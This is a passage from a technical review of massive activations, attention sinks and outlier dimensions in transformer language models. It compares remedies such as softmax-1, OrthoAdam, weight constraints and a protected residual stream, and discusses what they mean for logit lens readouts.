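A token that receives attention from the whole text also receives gradients from it. In most of the models tested, the first token's gradient was roughly 10 to 100 times as large as those of other early tokens. RMSNorm's derivative shrinks as the hidden state grows, so a massive activation weakens this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. RMSNorm's division by the hidden state's root mean square, which flattens vocabulary readouts, may therefore also keep training stable.

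Chen and colleagues tested this with *V-scale*, a change to the value path that reduces these gradients. Sinks remained, but massive activations became much smaller. A control that altered only the backward pass had the same effect. The evaluations covered only language modeling and finding information in long texts, so the effect on decoded words is unknown.

### Outliers at every token

Removing massive activations at the first token would not fix a readout that outlier dimensions distort at every token. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, treat these as separate problems with separate solutions. For attention, they add 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

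$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The weights can now add up to less than one, so a head can attend to almost nothing.

To avoid outlier dimensions, OrthoAdam modifies Adam, the usual optimizer (the algorithm that updates the model's weights). Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square for each weight separately, which gives the coordinate axes a special role. OrthoAdam first rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, computes the averages in the rotated coordinates, and then rotates the update back.

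Kaul and colleagues measured outliers by *kurtosis*, which is about 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few coordinates dominate. The table shows results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. "First-token attention" is how often the first token receives the most attention.

| Change | Perplexity | First-token attention | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
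| Neither | 22.9 | 53% | 515 | 142 |
| softmax-1 | 22.7 | 2% | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42% | 446 | 20 |
| Both | 22.8 | 2% | 10 | 7 |

Softmax-1 removed the attention sink but did not reduce the outliers at other tokens. OrthoAdam reduced those outliers but left most of the sink. Only the two together brought the first token close to normal.

These outliers could matter for a logit lens. Suppose the hidden state has 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 Small, and one of them causes all the excess kurtosis. A kurtosis of 142 would then mean that this coordinate holds about 43% of the state's squared length. It would flatten the readout by a factor of only 1.3. But if its column in the merged matrix were ordinary, it would also add a pattern to the logits at nearly every token, about 90% as strong as the content.

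Kaul and colleagues conclude that adaptive optimizers are the main cause of the outliers. In a shorter set of runs, Adam gave a kurtosis of 140, while plain gradient descent with momentum gave 5 but needed eight times as many steps. OrthoAdam gave 3, but only in combination with the other changes. Kurtosis rose to 323 with the ordinary softmax and to 381 with RMSNorm's usual separate gain for each coordinate.

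Low kurtosis also does not prove that a readout is free of distortion. With a single shared gain, as in these models, rotating every hidden state and making the opposite rotation in the unembedding matrix changes neither the logits nor the cosine similarities between states. The rotation can, however, reduce kurtosis from hundreds to 3 by spreading one large value over all the coordinates. A large vector common to every token could therefore remain after training with OrthoAdam in a less visible form, much like the constant vector shared by the GPT-Neo embeddings. The average cosine similarity between random tokens would show whether it had. Kaul and colleagues instead tested storage at low precision. Reducing the weights of their 1.4-billion-parameter model to 4 bits raised perplexity by about 0.3, compared with about 3,564 for the standard version.

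### Attempts that left large values in place

#### Forcing blocks to read the massive coordinates

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that later blocks read massive coordinates weakly, and they tried to prevent this by retraining their 1.28-billion-parameter model in three ways. The first fixed the attention value weights to a random matrix that preserves lengths. The second let those weights learn but still required them to preserve lengths. The third fixed the feed-forward input weights at random values.

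| Model | Perplexity | Massive coordinates | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14.21 | 10 | 2,270 |
| Value weights fixed | 14.67 | 7 | 2,080 |
| Value weights constrained | 14.24 | 10 | 2,120 |
| Feed-forward input weights fixed | 13.67 | 11 | 681 |

Massive activations remained in all three models. When one set of weights was made to read the massive coordinates normally, the others still read them weakly. Fixing the feed-forward weights reduced the largest activation by 70% and, surprisingly, improved perplexity. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues caution that part of the reduction may come from the block's lost ability to learn.

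None of these changes altered the final normalization or directly constrained the unembedding matrix, so there is no strong reason to expect better logit lens readouts. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not run a readout on any of the three models. The third is the most interesting to test because its massive activations are much smaller.

#### A separate stream for the answer

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether massive activations arise because one hidden state has to serve as both working memory and answer. The design, called Ledger Residuals, splits the hidden state into a scratch stream $D$, which blocks can write to and erase, and a protected stream $C$, which they can only add to:

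$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the unembedding matrix takes only $C$ as input. If the double role caused the outliers, $C$ should have none.

The table shows the results for models with 290 million parameters. The first column of numbers compares the average magnitudes of the largest and median dimensions. The second gives the share of layers in which the same dimension is largest. The third compares that dimension's magnitude at the start token with its average over all tokens.

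| Decoded state | Size relative to median | Share of layers | Start token relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 92% | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 58% | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, with a stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 96% | 4.69 |

The protected stream had a smaller outlier than the standard model, but the outlier was concentrated on the start token. Penalizing additions to the stream more heavily concentrated it further. Vemula concludes that the model depends on this feature and rebuilds it wherever it decodes its answer.

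A simpler possibility is that the outlier was copied from the scratch stream $D$ into the protected stream $C$ without being useful there. $C$ is a sum of mapped copies of $D$, and the map $P$ starts as the identity, which copies $D$ unchanged. The largest dimension is also number 22 in both streams. A version in which $P$ always blocked dimension 22 would help distinguish the two explanations.

The standard model is also a weak baseline because its largest dimension is no larger at the start token than at other tokens, so it looks more like an ordinary outlier dimension than a massive activation. Vemula trained each model with only one random seed and notes that massive activations are most extreme in much larger models.

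Vemula found no meaningful difference between the designs in perplexity or low-precision storage. A natural next test would be to apply a logit lens to the protected stream, because that stream exists only to be decoded. The concentration on the start token suggests that any remaining distortion would be worst there.

### Whether findings carry over to the original model

Heimersheim did not know whether findings from GPT-2 without LayerNorm would apply to the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution when using their models as stand-ins. Some internal features clearly remained after the removal of LayerNorm. The same three entropy neurons were identifiable, and patching gave very similar results at every layer of GPT-2 Small. A researcher who finds a name-copying attention head in the altered model therefore has good reason to look for it in the original.

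The case is weaker for vocabulary readouts, because removing LayerNorm changed the first token's norm, the denominator and the model's confidence, which affect those readouts most. A clear readout at the first token of the altered model would not mean that the original's readout there was reliable. It might not even show what the original's hidden state contains, since fine-tuning could have changed it. Any comparison therefore needs the control model that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned with LayerNorm, in which fine-tuning alone raised the attribution error and weakened the entropy neurons.

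Models trained from scratch are even less direct substitutes, because the coordinates of their massive activations also differ from one training run to the next. A general result may carry over, such as how much worse a logit lens performs at sink tokens when massive activations are present.

The most useful existing pair for such a test may be the standard 7-billion-parameter model from Sun and colleagues (2026) and the version with normalized block outputs. They have similar perplexity and almost the same sink ratio, but the largest activation is 3,818 in the standard model and 520 in the normalized one. If a logit lens matched the final output better in the normalized model, but only at tokens where the standard model has massive activations, those activations would be the likely cause of the difference. An improvement at all tokens would suggest another cause, such as less drift between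 layers, because normalizing each block's output also changes how the hidden state develops. Training a tuned lens on both models would help measure that drift.
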